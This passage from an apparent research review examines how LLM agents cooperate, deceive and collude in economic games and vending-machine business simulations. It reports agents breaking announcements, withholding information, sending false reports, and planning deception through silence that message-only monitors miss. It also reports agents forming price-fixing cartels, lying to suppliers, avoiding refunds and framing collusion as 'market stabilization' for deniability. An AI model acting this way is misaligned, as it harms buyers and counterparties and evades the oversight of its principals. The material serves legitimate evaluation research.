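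This is fairly good evidence that payoffs influence choices, but weaker evidence of dishonesty. The researchers wrote the announcements themselves so that every model would face the same situations. In most cases, the model's reasoning showed no awareness that it was breaking a promise. It may just have looked for the best move and ignored an announcement it hadn't written.

In a second set of experiments, models made their own announcements. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had groups of five agents play the same games for ten rounds. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose its move. How often a model broke its word depended on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 never did in a game where the group's reward depends on whoever makes the least effort, but it broke its word 62% of the time in a game where someone has to volunteer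 to accept a loss for everyone's benefit. Llama 4 Maverick's rate ranged from 10% to 99% across games.

But an agent can break its announcement without defecting. In the diner's dilemma, a group splits a restaurant bill equally, so each diner is tempted to order the expensive meal at the others' expense. Each diner earns 3 if all order the cheap meal and 2 if all order the expensive one. GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick agents both departed from their announcements in more than 96% of cases. The GPT-5.2 agents ordered the expensive meal every time and earned 2 each, while the Llama agents announced the expensive meal, ordered the cheap one and earned 2.99.

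Cooperative models can do worse when they play with different models. Shi's (2026) master's thesis on these experiments, *The Structure of Deception*, reports a diner's dilemma in which one Llama agent announced first in a group with four Claude agents. The Llama agent averaged 0.02 per round, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62. Llama tended to order the cheap meal when the others said they would, but the Claude agents ordered the expensive one anyway. In GT-HarmBench too, scores fell by 6 points on average when different models played each other, and the most cooperative models lost the most.

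### Fisheries and moral conflicts

GovSim, the 2024 simulation with the shared fishery, gives agents a harder problem because they have to think months ahead. It also has a version with shepherds on a common pasture and one with factory owners who balance production against pollution. Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models, and even the best made the resource last the full twelve months in fewer than 54% of runs.

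*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) uses a later version of the fishery, in which the prompt gives each fisherman the goal of optimising his income "in the long run over many months". An agent that helps to empty the lake in the first month has therefore failed at its literal objective.

One remedy was to give the agents reasoning they seemed to lack. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) quotes the added prompt, a warning that if everyone takes more than a certain amount, the resource will shrink next month. The warning made the fishing more sustainable without changing any payoffs. One would expect this if the agents had misunderstood the consequences, but the warning also suggests the same fair share to every agent, which helps the group agree on a number.

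Reasoning models free-ride more than other models in public goods games, where each player decides how much to pay into a shared pot. They do so even when they could join an institution that punishes free-riders.

Newer models still behave very differently from one another in fishing games. In *When Agents Lie*, each agent could take up to five fish per round from a lake that collapses if the total catch is too large. GPT-5.2 departed from its announced catch 74% of the time and Llama 4 Maverick 10%. Claude Opus 4.6 began at 95% and fell to 41% by the tenth round. These rates measure reliability rather than greed, because an agent can also depart from its announced catch by taking fewer fish.

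In most of these games, the only objection to defecting is that it lowers the other players' payoffs. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Piedrahita et al., 2025) adds a moral reason not to defect. Its simulation, MoralSim, puts the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game into settings where the most profitable action is also unethical, such as breaking a contract or violating users' privacy. Models did not consistently choose the ethical action, and more capable models were not generally more ethical. Their choices depended heavily on which game they were playing and whether their own survival in the game was at stake. Moral objections therefore have some influence on these models, but don't reliably outweigh the payoff.

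### When helping is free

In most of the games so far, an agent could gain by defecting. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed that motive in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*. They put ten copies of one model to work in a simulated company for twenty rounds. Each agent starts with its own share of a hundred pieces of information, such as a department's budget. It always has two tasks open, each requiring four particular pieces, and earns $10,000 for each task it finishes.

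A public directory shows who holds each piece. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks as often as it likes without penalty. An agent keeps any piece it sends. It can also send a false value, and if it does, only the recipient is penalized.

The agent's own payoff and the group's revenue are therefore

own payoff = $10,000 × (tasks the agent submits)

group revenue = the sum of all ten agents' payoffs

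Sending a piece of information to another agent doesn't change the first number and helps raise the second. The prompt told every agent to maximise the second number and cooperate with the others. The literal and intended objectives are the same here, and an agent that withholds information fails at both while gaining nothing directly.

As a baseline, Yadav and colleagues wrote a simple program that requests every missing piece, answers every request truthfully and submits each task as soon as it can. An agent requests pieces in one round and submits in the next, so it finishes two tasks every two rounds. Ten agents should therefore finish 200 tasks in twenty rounds (10 agents × 2 tasks × 10 two-round cycles). The program averaged 204 because, as pieces spread, some agents already held the ones they needed.

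The language models fell short of this. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of perfect play, OpenAI's o3-mini reached 50%, and the more capable o3 reached only 17%. Across the eight models, all from 2025, performance had almost no correlation with a standard ranking of general capability (r = 0.16). Eight models are too few to rule out a relationship, but the results show that a more capable model can be much worse at working with others.

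#### Unwilling or unable?

A low score could mean that agents refuse to help or that they are bad at the job. To find out which, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, the system sent every useful request, and the agents only had to answer requests and submit tasks. In the other, the system answered every request truthfully, and the agents had to ask and submit. The table shows tasks finished as a percentage of the number finished under perfect play.

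| Model | Normal run | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 70 | 75 |
| GPT-5 mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperates but is bad at the task. It does well when the system makes requests on its behalf and badly when it has to make them itself. o3, o3-mini and GPT-5 mini are competent but uncooperative. They finish more than 90% of the possible tasks when the system supplies the answers, but less than 20% when they have to supply the answers themselves.

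Modest withholding can do a lot of damage because a task needs all its pieces. In normal runs, o3 agents answered 60% of requests. At that rate, four independent requests would all be answered only about 13% of the time (0.6⁴). Agents can ask again later, but each delay uses up rounds.

Yadav and colleagues conclude that when requests are automated, any shortfall comes from agents withholding, delaying or falsifying information. Judging by their own figures, this seems to be only part of the cause. With automated requests, o3-mini answered 77% of requests but submitted only 61% of the tasks for which it had everything it needed. When the system answered requests on its behalf, it submitted every such task. The volume of automated requests may have distracted the agents from their own work. A fixed unwillingness to share would also not explain why o3-mini did far worse with automated requests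 than without them.

#### What the agents wrote to themselves

Each agent also recorded private thoughts before acting. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these for phrases about withholding information, using it as leverage or putting the agent's own tasks first. Such phrases appeared in 39% of o3's thoughts and in none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. One o3 agent wrote that a piece of information "will be a great bargaining chip". o3 and GPT-5 mini often wrote as if they were trading in a market, although the company has none.

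Self-interest could lead an agent to keep pieces to trade if it expects its colleagues to share only in return for something, even though it loses nothing at the time by sending them. But these agents had no reason to expect that from colleagues with the same cooperative instructions, and bargaining left all ten worse off.

Yadav and colleagues describe these failures as deliberate. That fits o3, but o3-mini used such language in only 0.1% of its thoughts, and GPT-5 mini in 8%. So two models with nearly the same score on the automated test may have failed for different reasons. The runs used to analyze the models' thoughts seem to differ from the main ones, since o3-mini finished 27 tasks per run rather than 103.

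#### Three fixes

The researchers then tried three changes. The first added a short protocol to the prompt, telling agents to request all the information they need, send what others request, and submit tasks as soon as possible. The second paid an agent $1,000 for each piece of information it shared. The third hid public system messages, the agent's record of its own earlier thoughts, and the board showing everyone's revenue. The figures are again percentages of perfect play.

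| Model | Normal run | Protocol | Bonus | Hidden board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 81 | 80 | 79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 69 | 62 | 55 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 63 | 60 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 82 | 67 | 58 |
| GPT-5 mini | 39 | 77 | 67 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 37 | 33 | 32 |
| o3 | 17 | 31 | 49 | 21 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6 | 10 | 7 | 12 |

The bonus for sharing nearly tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to 100. With the bonus, even an agent that cares only about its own payoff does better by sharing. Yadav and colleagues call the bonus a small incentive. It is a tenth of the value of a task, but a task can require four pieces from other agents, so the bonuses for one task could total 40% of its value.

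They also argue that incentives help models that are unwilling and protocols help models that are unable. The results fit this only loosely. The automated test classed GPT-5 mini as unwilling, yet the protocol helped it more than the bonus did. The bonus for sharing also seems to have changed how o3 approached the whole job, not just how generous it was. With the bonus, o3 answered 69% of requests, up from 60%, and submitted 77% of ready tasks, up from 45%.

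Hiding the board helped most of the weaker models, which is consistent with the idea that seeing colleagues' earnings encourages rivalry. But hiding it removed three kinds of information at once, so the result can't show which mattered. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with the board hidden, although its results varied so much between runs that the drop may be due to chance.

The protocol is the obvious first fix for a company that deploys such agents, since it costs nothing and was the best of the three fixes for five of the eight models. Even with it, o3 achieved less than a third of what perfect play would.

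### Deception among agents with the same goal

The free-help experiment shows that agents can withhold information without a clear incentive. *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for false statements. Four agents, all running GPT-5.4 at a low reasoning setting, explore four regions and gather supplies for a shared settlement. The settlement starts with 10 units of food and 8 of water, uses one unit of each per round and dies if either runs out. Each agent sees only the region it is in, so the group depends on the agents' reports.

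In each of ten rounds, an agent writes a private plan, may send a public and a private message, and then moves, gathers, deposits supplies or stays put. No prompt mentions honesty or deception. In one condition, all four agents have the same goal, to keep the settlement alive. In another, each agent's goal is to end with the most resources. A mixed condition combines these goals with a third, to visit every region. The researchers ran each condition 50 times.

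Deceptive messages made up 28.65% of those sent by aligned agents, compared with 21.65% for competing agents and 19.31% in the mixed groups. The researchers had expected competing agents to deceive more if conflicting incentives cause deception.

Part of the reason is that they compared each message with what the sender had seen for itself, so an agent that passed on a true report about a region it had never visited counted as fabricating. Aligned agents sent about twice as many messages as competing ones (0.86 per round compared with 0.41), and agents that share news freely are likely to repeat what others told them. The 28.65% therefore includes some honestly relayed reports, though it is unclear how many.

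The competing agents mostly kept quiet. Shi gives the full results in the thesis, where another language model compared each agent's private plan with its actions. An agent that planned to withhold information and said nothing counted as deceiving with intent.

| Share of agents' rounds | All aligned | Mixed | All competing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned deception, including planned silence | 4.75% | 10.15% | 24.65% |
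| Unplanned deception | 20.10% | 12.20% | 6.15% |
| Either kind | 24.85% | 22.35% | 30.80% |

Counted this way, the competing agents deceived more often than the aligned ones. In 93% of the rounds when they planned to deceive, they sent no deceptive message, so a monitor that read only their messages would have missed it. Whether silence should count as deception is debatable, since nobody had asked these agents to report, but it is how they acted on their conflicting goals.

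Bad incentives explain the planned deception in this experiment quite well, since it was about five times as common among competing agents as among aligned ones. They do not explain the aligned agents' false reports, which those agents' plans rarely mentioned. False reports became more common in every condition, rising from 5% to 15% of messages in the first round to 31% to 41% in the last. Shi suggests that the model tends to produce a plausible report when it has no information, and that agents who talk more have more chances to do so. In the later rounds, supplies were also lower, threats were more frequent and the end of the game was near, and the experiment can't separate these possible causes.

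If that explanation is right, giving agents a common goal would reduce hoarding and strategic silence but not invented reports, and it might even increase those by encouraging agents to talk. A designer would need to address invented reports separately, for example by requiring agents to say whether they saw something themselves or heard it from another agent.

The experiment tested only one model at one setting, and even the aligned agents had some reason to compete, because every agent's prompt mentioned a ranking by gold after the game. The deception had little visible effect on the outcome, since the settlement survived in every run with aligned or mixed agents and in 94% of runs with competing ones.

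### Fictional stakes and short menus

None of these choices affected a real autonomous weapon, fish stock or company's revenue. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in real use, or might treat the exercise as a puzzle and try to win. Cobben and colleagues used another model to check the written reasoning of ten models for signs of this, and it found them in only 0.34% of cases. That is somewhat reassuring, but a model can respond to the artificiality of a scenario without mentioning it.

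The short list of moves is a more serious limitation for studying how agents exploit literal objectives. In GT-HarmBench, the defence minister can only limit weapons or accelerate. A human adviser might propose inspections or a trial period, but the benchmark marks any answer other than those two actions as wrong. Similarly, a selfish agent can defect, but it can't rewrite the treaty or tamper with how its score is recorded, as the coding agents did when they rewrote their tests.

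When Yadav and colleagues offered agents a $1,000 bonus for each piece of information they shared, some agents began to send information that nobody had requested. The software ignored duplicates. Otherwise, an agent could have earned far more by sending the same piece to the same colleague repeatedly. In a real company, someone would have to think of that rule before the agents found the loophole.

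## Experiments on price competition and collusion

Pricing experiments give agents more options than a choice between cooperating and defecting, because a seller can set any price. They also use a literal objective that companies pursue, profit. Before language models, economists had found that simpler learning programs could arrive at high prices without any agreement. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested whether language models do the same.

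### Two sellers told to make a profit

In their main experiment, two agents each set the price of one firm's product for 300 rounds. Each unit costs 1 to supply. The products are similar but not identical, so a firm that charges slightly more than its rival keeps some of its customers. If the first firm charges p and the second charges r, the first sells

quantity = 100 × e^(4(2 − p)) / (e^(4(2 − p)) + e^(4(2 − r)) + 1)

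The 1 at the end stands for the option of buying nothing.

This formula gives two benchmarks. In the Nash equilibrium of a single round, both firms charge the competitive price of 1.47 and each earns about 22. Their joint profit is highest when both charge 1.92, the price a monopolist would choose for the two products, and each then earns about 34. But a firm that cuts its price from 1.92 to 1.66 earns about 41 for as long as its rival stays put, and the rival earns only about 20. The firms therefore face a social dilemma. (If they threatened a permanent price war, a discount factor of about 0.39 would be enough to sustain the monopoly price.)

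The agents never saw the formula. In each round, each agent's prompt contained both firms' prices for the last 100 rounds, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself the round before. The prompt gave long-run profit as the top priority and did not mention cooperation or retaliation. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

Fish and colleagues ran 21 games using GPT-4 with each of two prompts that differed by only a few lines. The first prompt repeated an instruction not to undermine profitability, while the second included a statement that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level. With the second prompt, prices averaged about 1.69 over the last 50 rounds. The first led to much higher prices, sometimes above 1.92, and profits close to the monopoly level.

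When Fish and colleagues asked agents whether undercutting usually sells more, the agents said yes every time, whichever prompt they had. The second prompt therefore gave them no new information, and its wording probably changed what they focused on. A company that tuned its prompt for profit could end up with wording that leads to collusion without intending to.

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt. The average price was 1.79, and profits were a little less than halfway from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The effect persisted, but it was smaller than two years earlier.

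### Fear of price wars

The agents may have kept prices high partly to avoid price wars. Their notes seldom mentioned price wars (in 239 of 88,419 sentences), but nearly always described them as something to avoid. To test whether such sentences affect prices, Fish and colleagues went back to an early round of a finished game, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its other notes and asked it for a price again. Over 3,024 trials, this raised the price by 0.039 on average. Sentences recommending undercutting lowered it by 0.038. Erasing the other notes cannot explain these opposite effects, because the researchers did it in both versions.

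This is good evidence that worry about price wars raises prices, but the effect in a single round is small compared with the total. Even with the second prompt, prices were about 0.22 above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues therefore call the worry a contributing factor.

The agents' rivals did not retaliate very strongly either. With the first prompt, when one firm lowered its price by 0.10, the other lowered its own by about 0.01 in the next round, and would lower it by about 0.02 in total if the first firm kept its price down. If this pattern also holds for large cuts, a firm that moved from 1.92 to 1.66 and stayed there would earn about 39 per round instead of 34, even after its rival dropped to about 1.87. On these figures, the rivals would probably not have started the price war that the agents were avoiding.

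When an agent with the first prompt played against one with the second, the second agent charged less and earned more. This result also shows that agents that kept prices high did not always serve their own firm well.

Less patience should make collusion harder, but the agents responded to instructions to be less patient only when those instructions were extreme. Fish and colleagues changed the second prompt to say that earlier profit is better than later profit, and the average price hardly moved. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, used an open model based on DeepSeek-R1 in a market with the same two benchmarks. Two agents with a discount factor of 0.95 settled at a price of 1.80, and two with a discount factor of zero settled at the competitive price.

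### Dividing the market

Sellers can also avoid competition by staying out of each other's markets. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, had two firms decide how much to make of two products, A and B. The price of each product was

price = 100 − (total quantity)/2

One firm could make product A for 40 per unit and product B for 50, and the other firm's costs were reversed. In the equilibrium of a single round, both firms make both products, each product sells for about 63, and each firm earns about 1,444. If each firm makes only the product it can make more cheaply, the price of each product rises to 70 and each firm earns 1,800. Either firm can then earn 200 more by also making 20 units of the other product, if its rival does not react.

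Lin and colleagues ran games of 50 rounds with six models, always pairing a model with a copy of itself. In one game with GPT-4.1, each firm ended up as the only seller of one product. Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they pay, fell to 73% of its competitive level, while two perfect monopolies would have reduced it to 67%.

Firms never returned to a market they had left. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents expected retaliation. But an agent that simply repeated whatever had recently been profitable would also have stayed away.

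Specialisation can be efficient, since it leaves each product to the firm with the lower cost. But efficiency can't fully explain why the models divided the market, because GPT-4.1 also did so when the costs were 49 and 50 and specialising saved almost nothing. Still, division alone doesn't prove harm, because a firm with a market to itself may keep producing a lot. Many of the six models divided the market, but only a few restricted output enough to harm buyers.

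### Private channels and secret tools

Agents that can talk to each other can agree on prices directly instead of relying on hints. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents had the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once and had agreed on explicit price floors by round 3. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate.

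With no direct way to communicate, the agents used a public listings board to match each other's prices to the penny. This is weaker evidence of collusion than the price floors, because competing sellers of the same product also tend to charge the same price. The markup over wholesale matters more, but Anthropic does not report it. Anthropic links the matching prices to the similarity of the agents, which often make the same choice in the same situation.

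Anthropic's agents had the private channel from the start, but Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) made it optional in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*. Neither of the two games they used involves prices. One is a card game about bluffing, and in the other, players gather apples and have to keep a river clean. Before play, an agent could accept either a secret channel to one other player or secret strategic hints for the two of them. The offer described the tool as unfair to everyone else, and the agent could refuse without a penalty.

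When the offer called the tools unfair, ten of the twelve models still accepted each tool at least 98% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5 72B always refused. When the offer described the same tools neutrally, Claude accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time, and Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also refused the tools when the offer called them unfair and accepted them when it didn't. Someone who wanted agents to collude could therefore make these models more likely to accept the tools by leaving out the word "unfair".

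Acceptance among the larger models fell sharply, to between 0% and 16%, when the offer raised ethical concerns. Three small models still accepted more than half the time. When the offer also warned of penalties such as disqualification, those three accepted between 33% and 65% of the time.

Zeng and Rudzicz also removed the instruction to maximise survival and points. GPT-4.1 then accepted the hints only 14% of the time, down from 100%, but it still always accepted the channel. DeepSeek-R1 accepted each tool less often. None of the eight open-weight models they tested changed, so the stated objective explains only part of the behaviour. The ten models that accepted the unfair tools also accepted fair ones, available to every player, at least 95% of the time, so some of them may accept whatever they are offered.

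Even so, accepting a secret channel changed play in the card game, which Zeng and Rudzicz ran with four small models. Partners mostly stopped challenging other players' claims and often promised not to challenge each other. Their average score roughly tripled.

### More sellers and different models

A closed market with two copies of the same model favors collusion. Real sellers may use different software, see different data and face new competitors, so they may collude less than the simplest experiments suggest.

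Keppo and colleagues changed these conditions one at a time, with ten runs of each. Their baseline was the pair of patient agents that charged 1.80, or 22% above the competitive price. That gap fell to 7% when one agent could not see its rival's past prices, and to 10% when one optimized only for immediate profit. Against Q-learning, an older kind of program that learns by trial and error, prices were 2% to 8% above the competitive level and never settled. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one made almost no difference, with prices still 21% above the competitive level.

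Adding sellers weakened collusion, but by less than the published percentages suggest. Three agents charged 2.00 on average, four charged 1.63 and five charged 1.51, and the five never settled on a stable price. Keppo and colleagues report these prices as 36%, 11% and 3% above the competitive level, but they compare all of them with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) gives a competitive price of 1.33 for four sellers in the same kind of market, and the price for five would be about 1.31. If the demand formula stayed the same as sellers were added, four agents charged about 23% above the competitive price and five charged about 15% above it.

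The most direct test of mixed models is Lee's own experiment. It put four sellers in each market and used a cheap model from each of four companies: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek model. Each combination played 20 games of 200 rounds. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. In the table, a profit score of 0 means competitive profit and 1 means monopoly profit. For buyers, a score of 1 means they did as well as under competition, and 0 means they did as badly as under a monopoly.

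| Sellers | Average price | Profit score | Buyers' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | −0.19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 0.94 |

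Mixing models did not reliably restore competition. As a group, the mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than the uniform ones, and the Gemini and Claude mixture was the most collusive of all. Only the market with one of each model came close to competitive prices. Differences between particular pairs are less certain, because Lee made many comparisons with only 20 games each.

Much of the pattern seems to come from each model's opening price. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50, both well above the monopoly price. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, after which these two models almost stopped changing them. After that, when a rival newly undercut them, they cut their own prices in response only about a fifth of the time, which looks more like inertia than a threat of retaliation.

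In four of the 20 games with only Gemini agents, all four agents kept their prices at 3.00. Hardly anyone bought at that price, so each seller earned less than half its competitive profit. By the demand formula, a seller that cut its price to 2.05 while the others stayed at 3.00 would have earned more than ten times as much as it did at 3.00. In their notes, the agents nevertheless described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. GPT agents' prices also drifted above the monopoly price in most of the games with only GPT agents. These high prices hurt buyers and also reduced profit, which was the agents' literal objective.

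A seller that keeps prices high can benefit less than its competitors. In the market with two Gemini and two DeepSeek agents, the DeepSeek agents charged about 0.06 less on average than the Gemini agents and earned considerably more, so an investigator looking for the firm that led prices upward would find one that gained less from the higher prices.

Pairs of models from different companies also colluded in *Institutional AI* (2026), which adds governance rules to Lin and colleagues' market. Lee reports that they colluded about as much as pairs of identical models.

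The information an agent receives can matter more than the model it uses. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied a market where the cheapest seller wins every customer. Agents that saw the full history of their rival's prices and set a new price every round kept prices high. Agents that received summaries and chose a range of prices for the next 25 or 50 rounds ended up pricing close to cost. Further tests in a market with differentiated products suggested that information was the main reason, because hiding the rival's prices or summarising the history lowered prices more than changing the form of the agent's answer did. This agrees with Keppo and colleagues' result for sellers with unequal data, though individual runs varied widely.

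No new seller enters the market in any of these experiments. In the closest case, Bichler and colleagues matched a language model agent against a fast learning algorithm that could see the agent's prices. The algorithm priced slightly below the agent and took 71% of the profit. After about 200 rounds the agent gave up its high price, and both prices fell. An aggressive new seller might break up collusion in a similar way.

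Some evidence also comes from a real market, although it concerns older software. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, which found that where two stations competed, profit margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. Competing algorithms can therefore lead to high prices outside simulations too. It is much less clear how often language models will do this in real markets, since the results depend on the model, the data it receives and its rivals.

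### Does collusion count as specification gaming?

An agent that keeps prices high does well on its literal objective, at least when the high prices are profitable. It may also defeat the intended objective, depending on what its principal wanted.

Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, and it said it would not, because fixing prices with competitors is illegal and unethical in many places. A shop owner who wants as much profit as possible within the law might be reassured by that answer and let a similar model set prices. If the model then agreed on a price floor with rival agents over a private channel, this would be specification gaming even though it raised the owner's profit, because the owner took it for granted that the model would stay within the law.

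If the owner would have welcomed the price floor, the agent has done what the owner wanted, so it is self-interested but has not gamed its objective.

The law makes the boundary harder to draw. Ghaemi points out in *Emergent Collusion in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Markets* that antitrust law generally looks for intent and an agreement, and agents that only watch each other's prices may have neither. A written price floor is much closer to an ordinary cartel than the high prices the two GPT-4 sellers set without communicating. An owner who asked for all the profit the law allows might get exactly that from tacit collusion. But owners can't safely assume they can blame the software. Fish and colleagues quote a US Department of Justice official as saying in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

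An explicit instruction can help show whether an agent has merely misunderstood its limits, as it did with the invalid sales in the sales-quota test. For pricing, the results conflict. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini responded to an instruction to avoid collusion. Lee reports that in *Institutional AI* (2026), a written ban alone did not reduce collusion.

Collusion also differs from most specification gaming in who has a reason to stop it. A support agent that closes unsolved tickets harms the company using it, so a company that discovers this will want to change the measure. A seller whose agent colludes successfully earns more and may never investigate why. The buyers who pay the higher prices have no say in the agent's prompt, so unless the seller fears the law or cares about them, pressure to change the objective has to come from outside the company.

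## Simulated businesses in which agents choose their own means

An agent that runs a whole business has more ways to raise its profit than one that only sets prices, because it also deals with suppliers, customers who complain, and competitors, and can mislead any of them. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, built a simulation in which models run vending machines and decide for themselves how to make money.

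### How the vending machines compete

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can from a vending machine. It searches the internet for suppliers, negotiates with them by email, moves deliveries from storage to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent goes more than ten days in a row without paying. A full year takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages.

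The suppliers are themselves AI models, according to the business magazine Inc. Some quote unreasonable prices or try to change the terms of a deal. Deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds.

In the Arena, the version with competition, several agents each run a machine at the same location for the same year. They can email each other freely, trade, and bargain down their own costs. They may cooperate, but each agent's score is its own final bank balance. Customers almost always choose the cheapest option, so the Arena resembles the textbook market in which the lowest price wins every sale.

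A bank balance leaves out much of what a real owner would worry about. For example, refusing a refund raises the balance immediately, but a lawsuit that arrived after the year ended would never lower it.

### Cartels in the first half of 2026

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, used several kinds of deception. According to Claude World, a website that retells Andon Labs' findings, it told a supplier that it was a loyal customer who ordered more than 500 units a month from that supplier alone. It had also bought from others, and the false claim helped it get a 40% lower price. In the Arena, it recruited all three of its competitors into a price-fixing cartel. In its review of the year, it listed "Refund Avoidance" among the strategies that had worked.

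Its successor, Opus 4.8, behaved better. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports finding no deception or power-seeking. The model still fixed prices, but less often than earlier Claude models. In one game, it wondered whether a competitor might report it for collusion, decided that the simulation allowed collusion, and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also threatened competitors in writing with a price war if they undercut the agreed prices. By contrast, the GPT-4 sellers in Fish and colleagues' pricing experiment kept prices high with hardly any retaliation.

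When Opus 4.8 turned down a chance to collude, it seemed worried about the consequences. In one case, it called collusion "risky and probably against the rules". Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, refused because it put ethics above short-term gains. This difference matters for incentive design because a model that refuses out of fear may start colluding once it learns that nobody enforces the rules.

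In June, Andon Labs put Claude Fable 5 into five Arena games with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that Fable 5 started every cartel, Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to collude, and GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, two models equally prone to forming cartels would differ by at least this much about one time in ten.

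Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more chances to collude. That is only part of the explanation, because the share of its emails about coordination was also more than twice that of Opus 4.8.

In its reasoning during one run, Fable 5 ruled out price fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but it later considered proposing a price agreement anyway because this could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". Zeng and Rudzicz had found that some models refused a secret channel only when the offer called it unfair, but here Fable 5 came up with the milder term "market stabilization" itself.

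Yet Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. The company speculates that the model's limits depend on how easy an act is to detect, because quiet price coordination is harder to spot than outright fraud. The model may also have refused because insurance fraud is difficult to describe in a way that sounds respectable.

### The $2.15 agreement

The best-known episode comes from July, when GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, competed in the Arena. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, describes the set-up. Each agent used a human name and knew that its competitors were AI models, but not which model was behind which name. The agents also had an email address for their management.

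All three were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, and promised they would all sell out at a profit within a couple of days. When the others agreed, Sol immediately lowered its own price to $2.14, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Reece (2026).

A bottle makes a profit of 65 cents at $2.15 and 64 cents at $2.14. Suppose customers split evenly between the three machines when prices are equal and all go to the cheapest one when they differ. Sol would then triple its sales by charging one cent less, and would earn about 2.95 times as much (3 × 0.64 ÷ 0.65) until the others reacted. The agreement made this possible by keeping the other two machines at $2.15.

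Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. The next day, it accused Sol of manipulation but said it would not report Sol, because undercutting was competition and not fraud. It then lowered its price to $2.14. Sol, which had broken the agreement first, complained to management and asked for Opus 5 to be fined or disqualified.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) quotes the automatic reply to every such complaint: "Report has been received and may or may not be acted upon." Management never intervened, so the complaint address didn't change anyone's payoff. It might still deter an agent that has never used it, but an agent that has received a few of these replies has little reason to fear being reported.

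A manager who did act would have had to decide what to punish. Sol wanted a penalty for breaking the agreement, but the break lowered the price, which benefited customers. By punishing it, management would have been enforcing the cartel.

TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi K3. Opus 5 also proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. At one point, it recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but it later proposed price floors and a division of products between sellers.

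Days earlier, Anthropic had said that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models, according to the technology site TechFeed. Both findings could be right if a model is honest with the people it works for but much less honest with their suppliers and competitors.

### Less collusion, but more invented quotes

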